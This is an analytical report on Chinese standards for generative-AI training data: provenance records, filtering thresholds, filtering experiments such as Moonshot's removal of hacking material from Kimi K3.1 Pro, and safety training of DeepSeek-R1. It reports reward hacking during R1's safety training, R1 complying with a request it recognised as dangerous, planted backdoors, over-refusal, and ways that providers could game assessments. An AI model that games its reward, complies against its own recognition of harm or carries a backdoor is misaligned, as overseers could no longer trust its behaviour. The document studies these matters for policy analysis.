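- **The books:** the contract, the distributor's commitments on source, quality and safety, the proof behind them, and the company's notes on its review. Each book's metadata must name the dataset and the distributor.
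- **The conversations:** for each one, the service, the user's identifier and the authorisation, plus evidence that the off switch works.

The file must also include the sampling results for each source, the legal grounds for using personal information, the intellectual-property policy and a log of what the company filtered out.

This company would still fail because its English text all comes from one dataset, and the standard requires several sources for each language. It would have to add and document a second English source, and show that it mixed any foreign text with domestic text in the same batch.

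GB/T 45652 requires the metadata for user conversations to include the user's identifier, but it also recommends removing identifying details from personal information. A company can do both by replacing names with codes and storing the key elsewhere, and the standard calls for separate storage of anything that could re-identify people. Without some identifier, the company could not find a user's conversations when that user asked for their deletion. Keeping one, however, creates a new record of which user said what to a chatbot.

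### Links, synthetic text and unknown origins

Some datasets contain only links to content. LAION-5B, a well-known collection for training image generators, is a list of several billion web addresses with captions. A developer downloads the list and then fetches the pictures. Under a note to section 4.1.3, the fetched material counts as self-collected, so the developer cannot rely on the licence for the list and needs its own collection records. This rule is sensible because the compiler of a list cannot license the pictures on other people's websites, and the picture at an address may have changed since the compiler saw it. Vandendriessche and colleagues use LAION-5B as a warning about poorly documented data because Stanford researchers found images of child sexual abuse among the linked pictures.

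Synthetic data, which a model generates for training another model, is harder to classify. If the company's own model wrote the text, it is "self-produced" and therefore self-collected. The company then needs collection records, but a timestamp and a model name provide little information. GB/T 45652 has a more suitable rule for data from a generative AI service. The provider must record who runs the service, which version produced the text, when, and under what identifier. However, this rule is in the section on fine-tuning, and the section on pre-training has no equivalent, so a company that pre-trains on synthetic data would fall back on the general rules.

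Even a perfect record of synthetic text traces it only to the model that wrote it. If that model was trained on pirated novels and now writes stories in their style, the record shows a lawful origin, a company's own software. Tracing the stories back to the novels requires examining the model's training data, which may belong to someone else or have no record.

Contracts may also restrict the use of text from another company's model, since many AI companies forbid customers to use the output to train competing models. The standard bars the collection of data that others have "expressly declared" off limits, and its examples are technical barriers and refusals by individuals. A ban in the terms of service is also express, so it should probably count, though neither standard mentions it. If it does, a provider that obeys the fine-tuning rule but ignores the ban will have recorded evidence of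 its own violation, including the version number and the date. A dishonest provider would leave the text out of the file or describe it as part of a web crawl. The second claim would be hard to disprove, since people have posted a lot of chatbot text online and a crawler records only the page's address.

The rules are weakest for open datasets whose own origins are unknown. If a seller offers a collection of books but cannot prove where it came from, the provider may not use it. If the same collection is posted online for free with an open licence, the provider has to comply with the licence, but section 4.1.3 requires no proof of where the books came from. GB/T 45652 requires the provider to keep any source information the samples already have, but if they have none, the names of the dataset and its compiler are enough. A provider can therefore have complete records without knowing the origin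 of any of the books. The general ban on infringement still applies, so the provider runs a risk if it uses pirated books. Version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework names unrecorded training data as a risk, which suggests that the committee is aware of the problem.

### Reading a record and verifying it

Most of the assessor's work on provenance consists of reading documents that the provider wrote. The assessor can verify some of them independently, by calling the seller named in a contract or opening a web address to see whether the text is there. Under the 2024 draft of GB/T 45652, assessors were to compare sampled web data with the recorded addresses and verify the integrity of the provider's logs. The final version dropped both steps, and the assessor now checks whether the metadata includes an address. The final text does mention checking a sample's source, so an assessor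 could still open the link, but the detailed steps do not call for it. Assessors now examine each item less closely but look at more of them, because the final version raised the sample from 100 items to at least 1,000.

A bigger weakness is that nothing in either standard proves that the company trained its model on the data in the file. A company could present a clean, well-documented dataset and train on a larger one that nobody outside the company has seen. Batch labels and usage logs make this harder, but the company writes those records itself.

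Researchers have been working on records that a developer cannot secretly change. These records rely on cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from files. If anyone alters a file, its hash changes completely. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that link a model's hash to the hashes of its datasets and training scripts, among other things. Anyone who downloads the model can then confirm that the statements refer to that exact file. The signature shows who made a claim and prevents undetected edits, but a developer can still sign a false claim.

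AIBoMGen, a system built by Vandendriessche and colleagues, creates the training record itself instead of leaving this to the developer. The developer uploads the data and settings to a platform, which runs the training, hashes everything and signs the result. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training run lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Developers can use only training methods that the platform has approved, which so far cover small classification and regression tasks. The system also misses poisoned or biased data as long as the files are in the right format. Its designers suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform. A Chinese regulator could plausibly take that role, but companies like DeepSeek write much of their own training software and would have to give up a lot of control.

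Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, let developers keep their own computers and software. Their method works roughly like this:

1. The developer declares in advance how each training step will update the model.
2. At every step, a program records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the parameters before and after the update.
3. The program signs each entry and links it to the one before, so that a later change to any entry breaks the chain.
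4. The program picks some steps at random and runs them again. If the declared data and method do not produce the recorded result, the developer has cheated.

To keep the overhead low, the program makes a fingerprint of the model by multiplying its parameters by a fixed set of vectors and hashing the much smaller result. Liu and Sharma prove that a change which leaves the fingerprint intact has to alter many parameters at once, which makes it easier to catch in a replay. Outsiders can use the finished record to check whether a particular text was in the training data. With this method, training a model with two billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

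That overhead is low enough to be practical, though the largest Chinese models are hundreds of times bigger than any that Liu and Sharma tested. The practical version also depends on the developer being unable to tamper with the disguised program that signs the entries, but a determined company with full control of its own machines might be able to do so.

Trade secrets are another obstacle, since companies rarely want to show anyone their data. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer first commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can then ask about the data, such as how many items came from a certain website, without receiving it. Liu and Sharma consider such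 methods too slow for practical use. They cite a system that needs just under a second per training step for a model with ten million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

All of these techniques start when the data reaches the training computer. They can prove that a company trained on a particular file of novels, but not that it obtained the file honestly. The contracts and collection records in section 4.1.3 cover how the company obtained the data. To link the two, a contract could include the hash of the delivered file, and an inspector could look for the same hash in the training record. No Chinese rule requires this yet.

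### Published summaries in the European Union

Under the Chinese standards, only the provider, its assessor and the authorities have access to the provenance file. A novelist who suspects that a chatbot was trained on her books can use the complaint channel or go to court, where the developer may have to produce its records, but she has no right to read the file before doing so.

The European Union requires developers to tell the public more about training data than China does. Its AI Act, which is binding, makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of the content they trained on, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026). A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign the code also keep fuller documentation for ten years after a model's release, and the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory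 body, can request it. They commit to respecting robots.txt and to giving copyright holders a contact for complaints. They must also have a copyright policy, though they need not publish it. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements but must still publish the summary.

The Chinese and European systems share several duties, including obeying robots.txt, putting a person in charge of copyright and providing a channel for complaints. They differ mainly in who can see the records and in how much detail. A Chinese assessor can pick a single page from the training data and demand its record, while a European reader gets an overview that can't be used to trace individual pages.

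Publishing an account of training data has an advantage over inspection, because the people who know most about a source can read the account. A website's operator has server logs showing which crawlers came and when, and could notice that a company's account is false. A Chinese assessor sees more detail but usually has nothing independent to compare it with. The European system is not strong on verification either. Kyrychenko and colleagues find no real-time monitoring of whether training data complies with copyright, and describe enforcement as entirely reactive.

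Under GB/T 45652's one small publication requirement, a provider that fine-tunes a model in several rounds must record and publish the date and content of each round's data changes. The assessment method covers only the recording, so a provider could probably pass without publishing.

### The draft on data rights

The Chinese government is also trying to make training data easier to obtain. MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026) reports that in June the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy, released the first national plan for AI data. In the plan, the agency promised clearer data rights and more high-quality datasets. On 26 November 2026 it published draft opinions on improving data rules for AI and gave the public until 6 December to comment. According to Xinhua, the draft contains twelve measures.

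The draft would confirm that a company may train on data it has a right to use, as long as it respects the law, its contracts and other people's rights. If a purchase contract does not specify the data's purpose, the buyer could use it for training on the same conditions. This would resolve the doubt about the distributor's contract for the company with the 40,000 books, but not the doubt about the authors' copyright.

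A system of registration is more important for provenance. The agency encourages companies to register their rights in data and supports AI developers in buying registered data. A registration certificate would be an important factor in deciding whether a buyer took reasonable care, whether it was at fault, and whether to reduce or waive its liability. Buyers would therefore have a strong reason to prefer data with a documented owner. They would also have less reason to investigate for themselves, although the standard obliges them to review the seller's proof. A certificate's value depends on how carefully the registry checks the claim behind it, and the draft has no rules on that.

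The draft only "supports" companies in recording the source, authorisation and processing of data, whereas the standard requires source records. This is close to the approach Lin Tao (2025) recommended in the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences*, which was to be lenient about what goes into a model and strict about what comes out, with an exemption for intellectual property. The agency did not adopt the exemption, and the draft repeatedly protects copyright. But the draft also lets a company keep its rights in a model it has already built if the data later turns out to be non-compliant, provided the company accepts its legal liability and breaks no other law. For example, a developer that learns after building a chatbot that its book corpus was pirated might have to pay the authors but could keep selling the chatbot.

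## Filtering the training data

Data with a complete provenance record can still contain terrorist propaganda, so the Chinese standards also require providers to check their data and remove illegal and unhealthy information before training. According to Bit Wise, Chinese industry analysts call this approach "safe in, safe out", on the theory that a model will not produce what it never learned from. Both "safe in" and "safe out" are doubtful, because the thresholds let a good deal through and experiments show that removing text works much better against some kinds of knowledge than against bad behaviour.

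### From the first sample to the final check

GB/T 45654-2025 sets out four steps:

1. Before collecting from a source, the provider assesses a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the provider may not collect from that source.
2. After collection, the provider samples each source again and may not train on any that exceeds the same 5 percent.
3. The provider filters all the remaining data, whether text, images, audio or video.
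4. An assessor checks the result for each type of data. Of at least 4,000 items examined by hand, 96 percent must be free of the relevant risks. Keyword searches, classification models or similar tools then test at least a tenth of the data, and here the pass mark is 98 percent.

The first two steps accept or reject whole sources. If 6 percent of a forum's posts are illegal or unhealthy, the provider cannot use any of the forum's posts, even if its filter could have removed the bad ones. The second sample is useful because websites change, and a crawler may fetch pages that were not in the first sample.

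Neither the main standard nor its companion on training data specifies how large these samples must be. If 8 percent of a source is bad, a provider that checks 100 items has an 18 percent chance of finding five or fewer bad ones and accepting the source. A provider that checks 1,000 items would almost never accept it. A data supplier also counts as a single source, so it could combine a collection that is 8 percent bad with an equally large one that is 1 percent bad and deliver a source that is 4.5 percent bad.

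In the main standard, the 96 and 98 percent marks are in an appendix "for reference". The companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652, 2025), has them in its main text. However, it samples the training data as a whole rather than each type separately, so a small, dirty collection of images could go undetected among billions of clean texts.

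### Keywords, classifiers and reviewers

The provider must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. The minimums for the risks in groups A.1 and A.2 total only 2,500 terms, so the provider chooses what the other 7,500 are about. Weekly updates make sense because new slogans and nicknames keep appearing. But neither standard requires providers to filter old data again when the library changes, and a new keyword has no effect on a model that has already been trained.

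A keyword search is fast and inexpensive to run, but it flags every text that contains a listed word, whether the text endorses the subject or only mentions it. If a terrorist group's name is on the list, the search flags a recruitment leaflet for the group, a news report about its attacks and the court judgment against its leader. It also misses propaganda that avoids the listed words, for instance by replacing a sensitive term with one that sounds the same. GB/T 45652 requires an "ambiguity library" alongside the keywords but doesn't define the term. The library is presumably meant for words whose meaning depends on context.

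A classification model can do better than a keyword filter because it uses the whole text. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, and it then estimates the probability that each new document is bad. The provider removes documents that score above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more bad content but also removes more harmless text. With enough labelled leaflets and judgments, the model can learn to tell them apart. It also learns the annotators' opinions on vaguer matters, such as what harms the national image. In CSET's translation of the main standard, classification models have to cover all 31 risks, while the keyword library only has to cover 17.

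Human reviewers understand context best, but they are too slow to filter a whole dataset. At a minute per item, one reviewer would need 67 hours to check 4,000 items and more than 8,000 working years to check a billion.

Providers can save effort by running the keyword search first and sending only the matches to a classifier. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this method to find biology texts that might help someone make a weapon. Their keyword list, with terms such as "pathogen", flagged 9.36 percent of the documents for the last phase of training. The classifier then cleared almost half of these, leaving 4.96 percent to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

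GB/T 45652 adds rules for particular kinds of data. Text requires keyword and ambiguity libraries and a classifier for private and sensitive information. Images and audio require their own recognition tools, and video requires a method that builds on both. The provider must also build separate keyword libraries and classifiers for each language. Taken literally, a model trained on 100 languages would need 100 sets of these tools. If the provider translates data, it must check that the translation is as safe as the original. It must also log what it filtered, how, and with what result.

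### What the pass marks allow

Suppose that 4.8 percent of a source is bad, so that it just passes the 5 percent limit. The provider's filter catches 60 percent of the bad documents and removes nothing else. Of every 1,000 documents, 48 were bad and about 19 of those remain, in a collection that has shrunk to 971. The bad share is now 1.98 percent, which just meets the 98 percent mark. In general, if a share *b* of the source is bad and the filter catches a share *r* of that, the share left is *b*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *br*). For the same source, filters of different quality would give these results:

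| Bad content caught | Bad share left | Bad documents per billion | 96% mark | 98% mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4.8% | 48 million | Fail | Fail |
| 20% | 3.9% | 39 million | Pass | Fail |
| 60% | 2.0% | 20 million | Pass | Pass |
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 million | Pass | Pass |
| 98% | 0.1% | 1 million | Pass | Pass |

A filter that misses two fifths of the bad content therefore passes, even though it leaves about 20 million bad documents in every billion. The pass marks give providers no reason to filter more thoroughly.

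The requirements are even less demanding for rare material. If one document in 100,000 explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen, a billion documents contain 10,000 such explanations. A filter could miss all of them without noticeably affecting the score.

The table also assumes that the final check recognises bad content perfectly. In practice, the machine check uses a classifier, and the standard does not require the assessor to use a different one from the filter. If the assessor uses the same classifier with the same threshold, the data will score 100 percent however much bad content remains, because the filter has already removed everything the classifier would flag.

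Even with an independent classifier, the score depends on how sensitive the classifier is, so a provider can improve its score by choosing one that misses more bad documents. If 3.5 percent of the documents in a dataset are bad, a lax classifier that detects 40 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of the harmless documents would flag 1.6 percent of the dataset, and the dataset would pass. If only 1.5 percent are bad, a stricter classifier that detects 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless documents would flag 2.2 percent, and this cleaner dataset would fail.

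The hand check offers some protection against this. Its sample is large enough that a dataset with 4.8 percent bad content would pass only about 1 percent of the time. But reviewers still have to interpret the vaguer risks, and two careful teams could disagree by enough to change whether a dataset passes.

GB/T 45652 contains a much stricter test that is hard to reconcile with these marks. The assessor draws at least 1,000 items after processing, and none may contain illegal or unhealthy information unless the provider has recorded the problem and kept the item out of training. If 2 percent of the data is bad, the chance that a sample of 1,000 has no bad items is about two in a billion. A provider would need fewer than one bad item in 1,400 to have an even chance of passing. Assessors probably apply this test more leniently than it is written, because otherwise the 96 and 98 percent marks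 would be pointless.

Fine-tuning data has to meet a higher standard than pre-training data. After filtering, it must not contain any "known" risky content. Under the main standard, a single illegal or unhealthy item found in a manual check invalidates a whole batch of ordinary annotated data. This is reasonable because fine-tuning sets are small and directly shape how the model answers. But it makes safety training harder, because examples that teach a model to refuse requests for incitement have to contain such requests, and GB/T 45652 makes no exception for them. GB/T 45652 also recommends, but does not require, that providers look for poisoned data, which an attacker has planted to make the model misbehave.

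Neither standard penalises a provider for removing too much. A cautious company can delete every document that mentions a sensitive subject and pass easily, but its model will know less. Bit Wise quotes an Alibaba article from April 2024 that asked regulators to avoid "excessive control at the input end" and to put more of the restrictions on the output. Chinese developers already had trouble finding good data free of pornography, so having to delete harmless documents made the shortage worse.

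### Mixing domestic and foreign text

Providers must also combine foreign data with a "reasonable" share of domestic data, which affects the makeup of the text left after filtering. The standards don't explain this rule, but a plausible reason is that a model tends to describe a subject the way most of its training text does. A foreign newspaper may describe Chinese policy critically for years without printing a sentence that a reviewer would call incitement. A filter for the listed risks would leave most of those articles in place, and adding domestic text would reduce their share of the training data.

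China already censors its websites, so a filter will probably find less political content to remove there than in foreign sources. This could push a provider towards domestic text even without the mixing rule, because a foreign source is more likely to exceed the 5 percent limit. Domestic text still has to go through the same filter, and neither standard exempts official sources.

The assessor looks for a mix of foreign and domestic text within each training batch, so a provider cannot train on foreign text for months and add the domestic text at the end, when it might affect the model differently. But the rule is vague, so it is hard to tell whether a provider has broken it unless the provider used no domestic data at all.

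### Experiments with filtered models

To find out what filtering does to a model, researchers have to train two versions that differ only in their data. This is expensive, so the controlled studies use models much smaller than commercial ones. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document with at least two terms from their biology keyword list, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in the last phase.

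They then tested the models on biology questions that could be relevant to weapons. Many such published questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 percent. So they removed the easily guessed ones and also used a version in which the model does not see the answer options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

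The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopaedia text, but the same training did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This resistance is especially valuable for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train it further.

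However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it. In one test, the researchers supplied the abstract of a scientific paper with a question about it, and the filtered models answered well. A chatbot with web search could get the same help. Circuit breaking prevented models from using supplied text in this way, so it complements filtering, but no combination of methods withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. The researchers also added false biology texts to the training data, which often raised the models' scores.

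Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, even though larger models can learn more from less text. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. In one series of models they deleted whole documents, and in another they hid only the medical tokens within each document and let the model learn from the rest.

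Hiding tokens worked far better than deleting whole documents. At the largest size, the model trained with hidden tokens was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. Deleting documents was equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of only about 30. On medical exam questions, the filtered models performed roughly at chance, without a noticeable loss in other subjects. The Chinese standards require providers to remove bad information "from the data", which seems to allow cutting a passage out of a document and keeping the rest. A provider could therefore hide tokens and lose less harmless text than by deleting documents.

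The result depends on how much of the unwanted text the filter finds. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labels as the main obstacle and notes that filtering fails when developers find only half of the harmful samples. A filter that catches 60 percent, enough to pass the Chinese check in the example above, is close to that point. Developers can catch more by lowering the threshold, but this also removes more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a filter that caught 98 percent of the harmful text but removed over 8 percent of the training data, and more than half of what it removed was harmless. Rathi and Radford found that even poor classifiers can work well if the developer accepts this loss and trains the model for long enough.

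These successes all involve factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point to two other teams that filtered out toxic and other harmful text, then trained the models to behave safely, and found them sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as being abusive or going along with a harmful request. A model needs no special facts to be rude, and it may need to have seen abuse to recognise and refuse it. Rathi and Radford's medical models fit this explanation, since they learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

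If this is right, filtering is poorly suited to much of the list of 31 risks. Discrimination, obscenity and insults are mostly tendencies, and the political risks are mixed. A filter could keep a model from learning about an event that few documents describe, but it could hardly stop the model from drawing an unwelcome conclusion from facts it still knows. A user could also paste in an article about the missing event and ask for a summary. Neither study tested political content, so this is an extrapolation from biology and medicine, but it suggests why the standard also tests the model's answers.

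### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot published a rare comparison of a large commercial model with and without part of its training data. It had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, because it planned to release the weights. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company did not want the release to take AI's hacking ability beyond the best that already exists. None of the 31 risks covers hacking, so Moonshot voluntarily went beyond the filtering rules. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware.

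Moonshot noticed that its model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws during the later stages of training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes two causes the company identified. The general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, contained texts about computer security. The tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for success, included security exercises. Moonshot removed the texts and the exercises but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

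Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives 33.3 percent for the predecessor, Kimi K3, and 85.7 percent for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model.

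The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The version without cuts had a success rate 57 percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, Kimi K3, and the cuts erased about a sixth of that gain. The released model still succeeds at more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

Several factors probably explain why removal achieved so much less here than in the biology experiments. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start, whereas Moonshot made its cuts at later stages, after the underlying model had learned from its pre-training data. Hacking also overlaps heavily with programming. Someone who can read complicated code and find mistakes already has most of the skill needed to exploit them, and Moonshot wanted to keep that skill. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, much as the open-book test supplied the scientific abstract,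 so a model that had never read about a particular flaw could still work it out from the code.

Moonshot defends the release by saying that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models also help defenders inspect old software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, broadly supports the first claim. It reports that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three simulated computer networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. Its predecessor had trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

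People who download the weights can also try to train the missing skill back in. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be the cost of good training texts, since the collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create. Training texts for hacking are easier to get, because security researchers routinely publish detailed explanations of the flaws they find.

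## Safety training and the test of raw output

A model trained on carefully filtered text can still insult people, explain how to commit a crime or draw an unwelcome political conclusion. GB/T 45654-2025 therefore also has rules on how developers train the model to answer and sets pass marks for the answers. The main pass mark, 90 percent, applies to the model's raw output ("model-generated content" in CSET's translation).

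### What counts as raw output

The standard's definition of raw output excludes a filter's stock refusals, so a provider with an unsafe model has to change the model itself, usually by training it further. The restriction then becomes part of the model's parameters.

DeepSeek's own figures show how much the definition matters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the company's reasoning model R1, reports the results of putting 1,120 risky questions to R1 and to the general-purpose model V3. DeepSeek tested each model alone and then with the filter it uses in its own service.

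| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals | At least 90% of answers not unsafe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | No |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | Yes |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | No |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | Yes |

Both models would clear a 90 percent mark only with the filter. The comparison with the Chinese test is rough. DeepSeek's four main categories are discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, with none for political content. An American model, GPT-4o, graded the answers. R1 also dates from January 2025, before the standard took effect.

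DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 as a service to build a similar filter, but anyone who downloads the open weights can ignore the advice.

Some cases are less clear. Alibaba keeps a library of pre-approved answers to common questions, according to AI Safety in China. The model doesn't write these answers when a user asks, so they should not count as raw output. If a provider instead uses hidden instructions to tell the model with every question to avoid certain subjects, the model still writes the answer and nothing processes it afterwards, so the answer seems to count. The restriction is not in the parameters, however, and would disappear if someone ran the weights without the instructions. It is harder to say whether a constraint on the model's choice of words during generation counts as other processing.

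Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before the answer, and a service can hide these steps from the user. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, R1 without its filter scored 58 percent for safety with the reasoning hidden and 35 percent with it included. The standard doesn't mention reasoning, but its definition of raw output seems to cover it, since the model outputs these steps directly. If so, providers of reasoning models would have a harder test to pass.

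The test procedure also has no step for switching the filters off. An assessor who types the questions into the public app would measure the whole service, including the checks on what users type. To measure raw output, the assessor needs a direct connection to the model. The provider can easily arrange one, but would get a better score by leaving the filters on.

### Safety as a training goal

Section 5.1 makes safety a main measure of quality during training and suggests two optional methods. A provider may use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and test it again after each change. It may also fine-tune the model on labelled safety examples.

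The standard defines the bank as questions that can make the particular model produce risky output. Questions the model already handles well do not belong in it, so the provider has to keep finding new ones as the model improves.

The standard sets no minimum amount of safety training. A company could do very little, keep records of it and still formally satisfy section 5.1, though its model would probably fail the output test.

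After launch, when monitoring turns up a safety problem, the provider must deal with it promptly and also improve the model, for instance through targeted fine-tuning. A new filter rule may stop a bad answer the same day, but it does not satisfy the duty to improve the model.

Section 5.1 also requires regular checks for backdoors. The output test will rarely catch one, because its 1,000 ordinary questions are unlikely to include the hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase that an attacker planted in the training data. A provider that finds a backdoor must deal with it, for example by fine-tuning or by "unlearning", an attempt to erase something the model has learned.

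The standard does not specify a method for finding backdoors or define "regular". The assessor reads the provider's plans and records but does not search the model for backdoors. If the provider's detection method is poor, its records would therefore show no backdoor even if the model has one.

### Labelling the safety examples

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) set out the detailed rules for safety examples in GB/T 45674, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025). The standard distinguishes fine-tuning examples, which pair a question with one good answer, from preference examples, which have several answers to the same question. In a preference example, the annotator scores or ranks the answers so that the model learns which kind to avoid.

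An appendix gives sample questions, each with a good and a bad answer. One question is how to download pirated software. The good answer declines to help, explains that this violates copyright law and suggests buying the software or using a free legal alternative. The bad answer points out how much money piracy saves, warns about viruses and offers download addresses. Another question is how to build a perpetual-motion machine. The good answer explains that the laws of thermodynamics rule out such a machine, rather than refusing to respond. The bad answer gives three steps for building one and wishes the user success.

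Safety examples therefore have to contain risky questions, and some contain risky answers. GB/T 45652 bans risky content with no exception for these examples. The more practical GB/T 45674 bans risky content in safety data only from the answers in fine-tuning examples and the preferred answers in preference examples.

An annotation team has four roles. Executors write or label the examples, reviewers check them, arbitrators settle disagreements, and supervisors inspect the process. All must be trained and pass an exam on the law, the annotation rules and how to recognise risks. If the rules change significantly, they must retrain and retake the exam. The final text only forbids the same person from being both executor and reviewer on one task, whereas the April 2024 draft, also translated by CSET, forbade anyone from holding more than one role.

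At least one reviewer must approve each safety example. For "functional" data, which teaches the model to do tasks, a spot check of each batch is enough. If more than 5 percent of the safety examples fail the check, the whole batch is void. Otherwise, the organisation running the annotation corrects the faulty examples and checks them again.

GB/T 45674 also recommends at least 200 safety examples for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in total, and that safety examples make up at least 3 percent of all annotated data. The 3 percent share calls for more than 6,200 safety examples only when the dataset has more than about 207,000 examples. The assessor looks up the share, but the list of expected results gives no figure for it, so a provider can fall below 3 percent without failing.

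The draft recommended a share of 30 percent of the fine-tuning annotations. The final text doesn't explain the cut. A plausible reason is that a model trained on refusals in about a third of its examples may learn to refuse too often, which the standard also penalises. Annotation is also expensive, and the companies that helped draft the text would have had to pay for it.

### How Chinese developers train for safety

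*DeepSeek-R1* describes one company's method in unusual detail. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, and for safety the procedure went like this:

1. DeepSeek collected 106,000 questions with answers that a model had written, each with the label "safe" or "unsafe" according to the company's guidelines.
2. It trained a second model, called a reward model, on these labels, so that it could score new answers for safety.
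3. R1 wrote a group of answers to each question, and the reward model scored each one, including the reasoning that led up to it.
4. The training made answers with above-average scores more likely and answers with below-average scores less likely.

In the last step, each answer gets a value of (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *r* is its reward, *m* the average reward of the group and *s* the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. In a simplified example, a group has 16 answers, and each safe answer gets a reward of 1 and each unsafe one 0. If 12 answers are safe, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each safe answer then gets a value of +0.58 and each unsafe one −1.73, so the rarer unsafe answers get the strongest correction. If all 16 are safe, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. This explains why the standard's bank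 consists of questions that make the model fail, and why the provider has to keep updating it.

DeepSeek used the safety and helpfulness rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. It found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores from the reward model without giving better answers. This limits how much safer a company can make a model by training it for longer.

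The standard's requirement for a reviewer seems feasible at this scale. At a minute per item, one person could check 106,000 examples in less than a working year.

Alibaba described its methods in an April 2025 report with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, the first organisation on the standard's list of drafters. According to AI Safety in China's summary, the methods include fine-tuning on good answers and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Alibaba tailors the data to Chinese regulations and culture. Its annotators follow detailed rulebooks, and the system logs their work.

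Alibaba also does more than the standard requires. It has a platform called Moyu for simulating attacks on deployed models. Another tool, RedChain, automatically writes attacks that can combine text with images, switch languages or run over several turns of conversation. The standard's output test consists only of questions and answers. As Bit Wise points out about the 2024 draft, the standard doesn't require "red teaming", in which testers try to trick a model into misbehaving.

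Other groups have added safety training to R1 since its release because its weights are open. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) describes an illegal request for which R1's reasoning recognized the danger but its answer complied anyway. The researchers concluded that R1 had the necessary awareness but lacked instructions for acting on it. They explicitly told R1 to refuse harmful requests, aiming to use the resulting reasoning and refusals to train smaller models. This avoids paying people to write the examples, but a provider that used such data for a Chinese service would still need a person to approve each example.

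*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) presents safer versions of R1 and of the smaller models derived from it. The safer version of the full model is called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Half a year later, Huawei and Zhejiang University gave the same name to a different model, also made by training R1 further.

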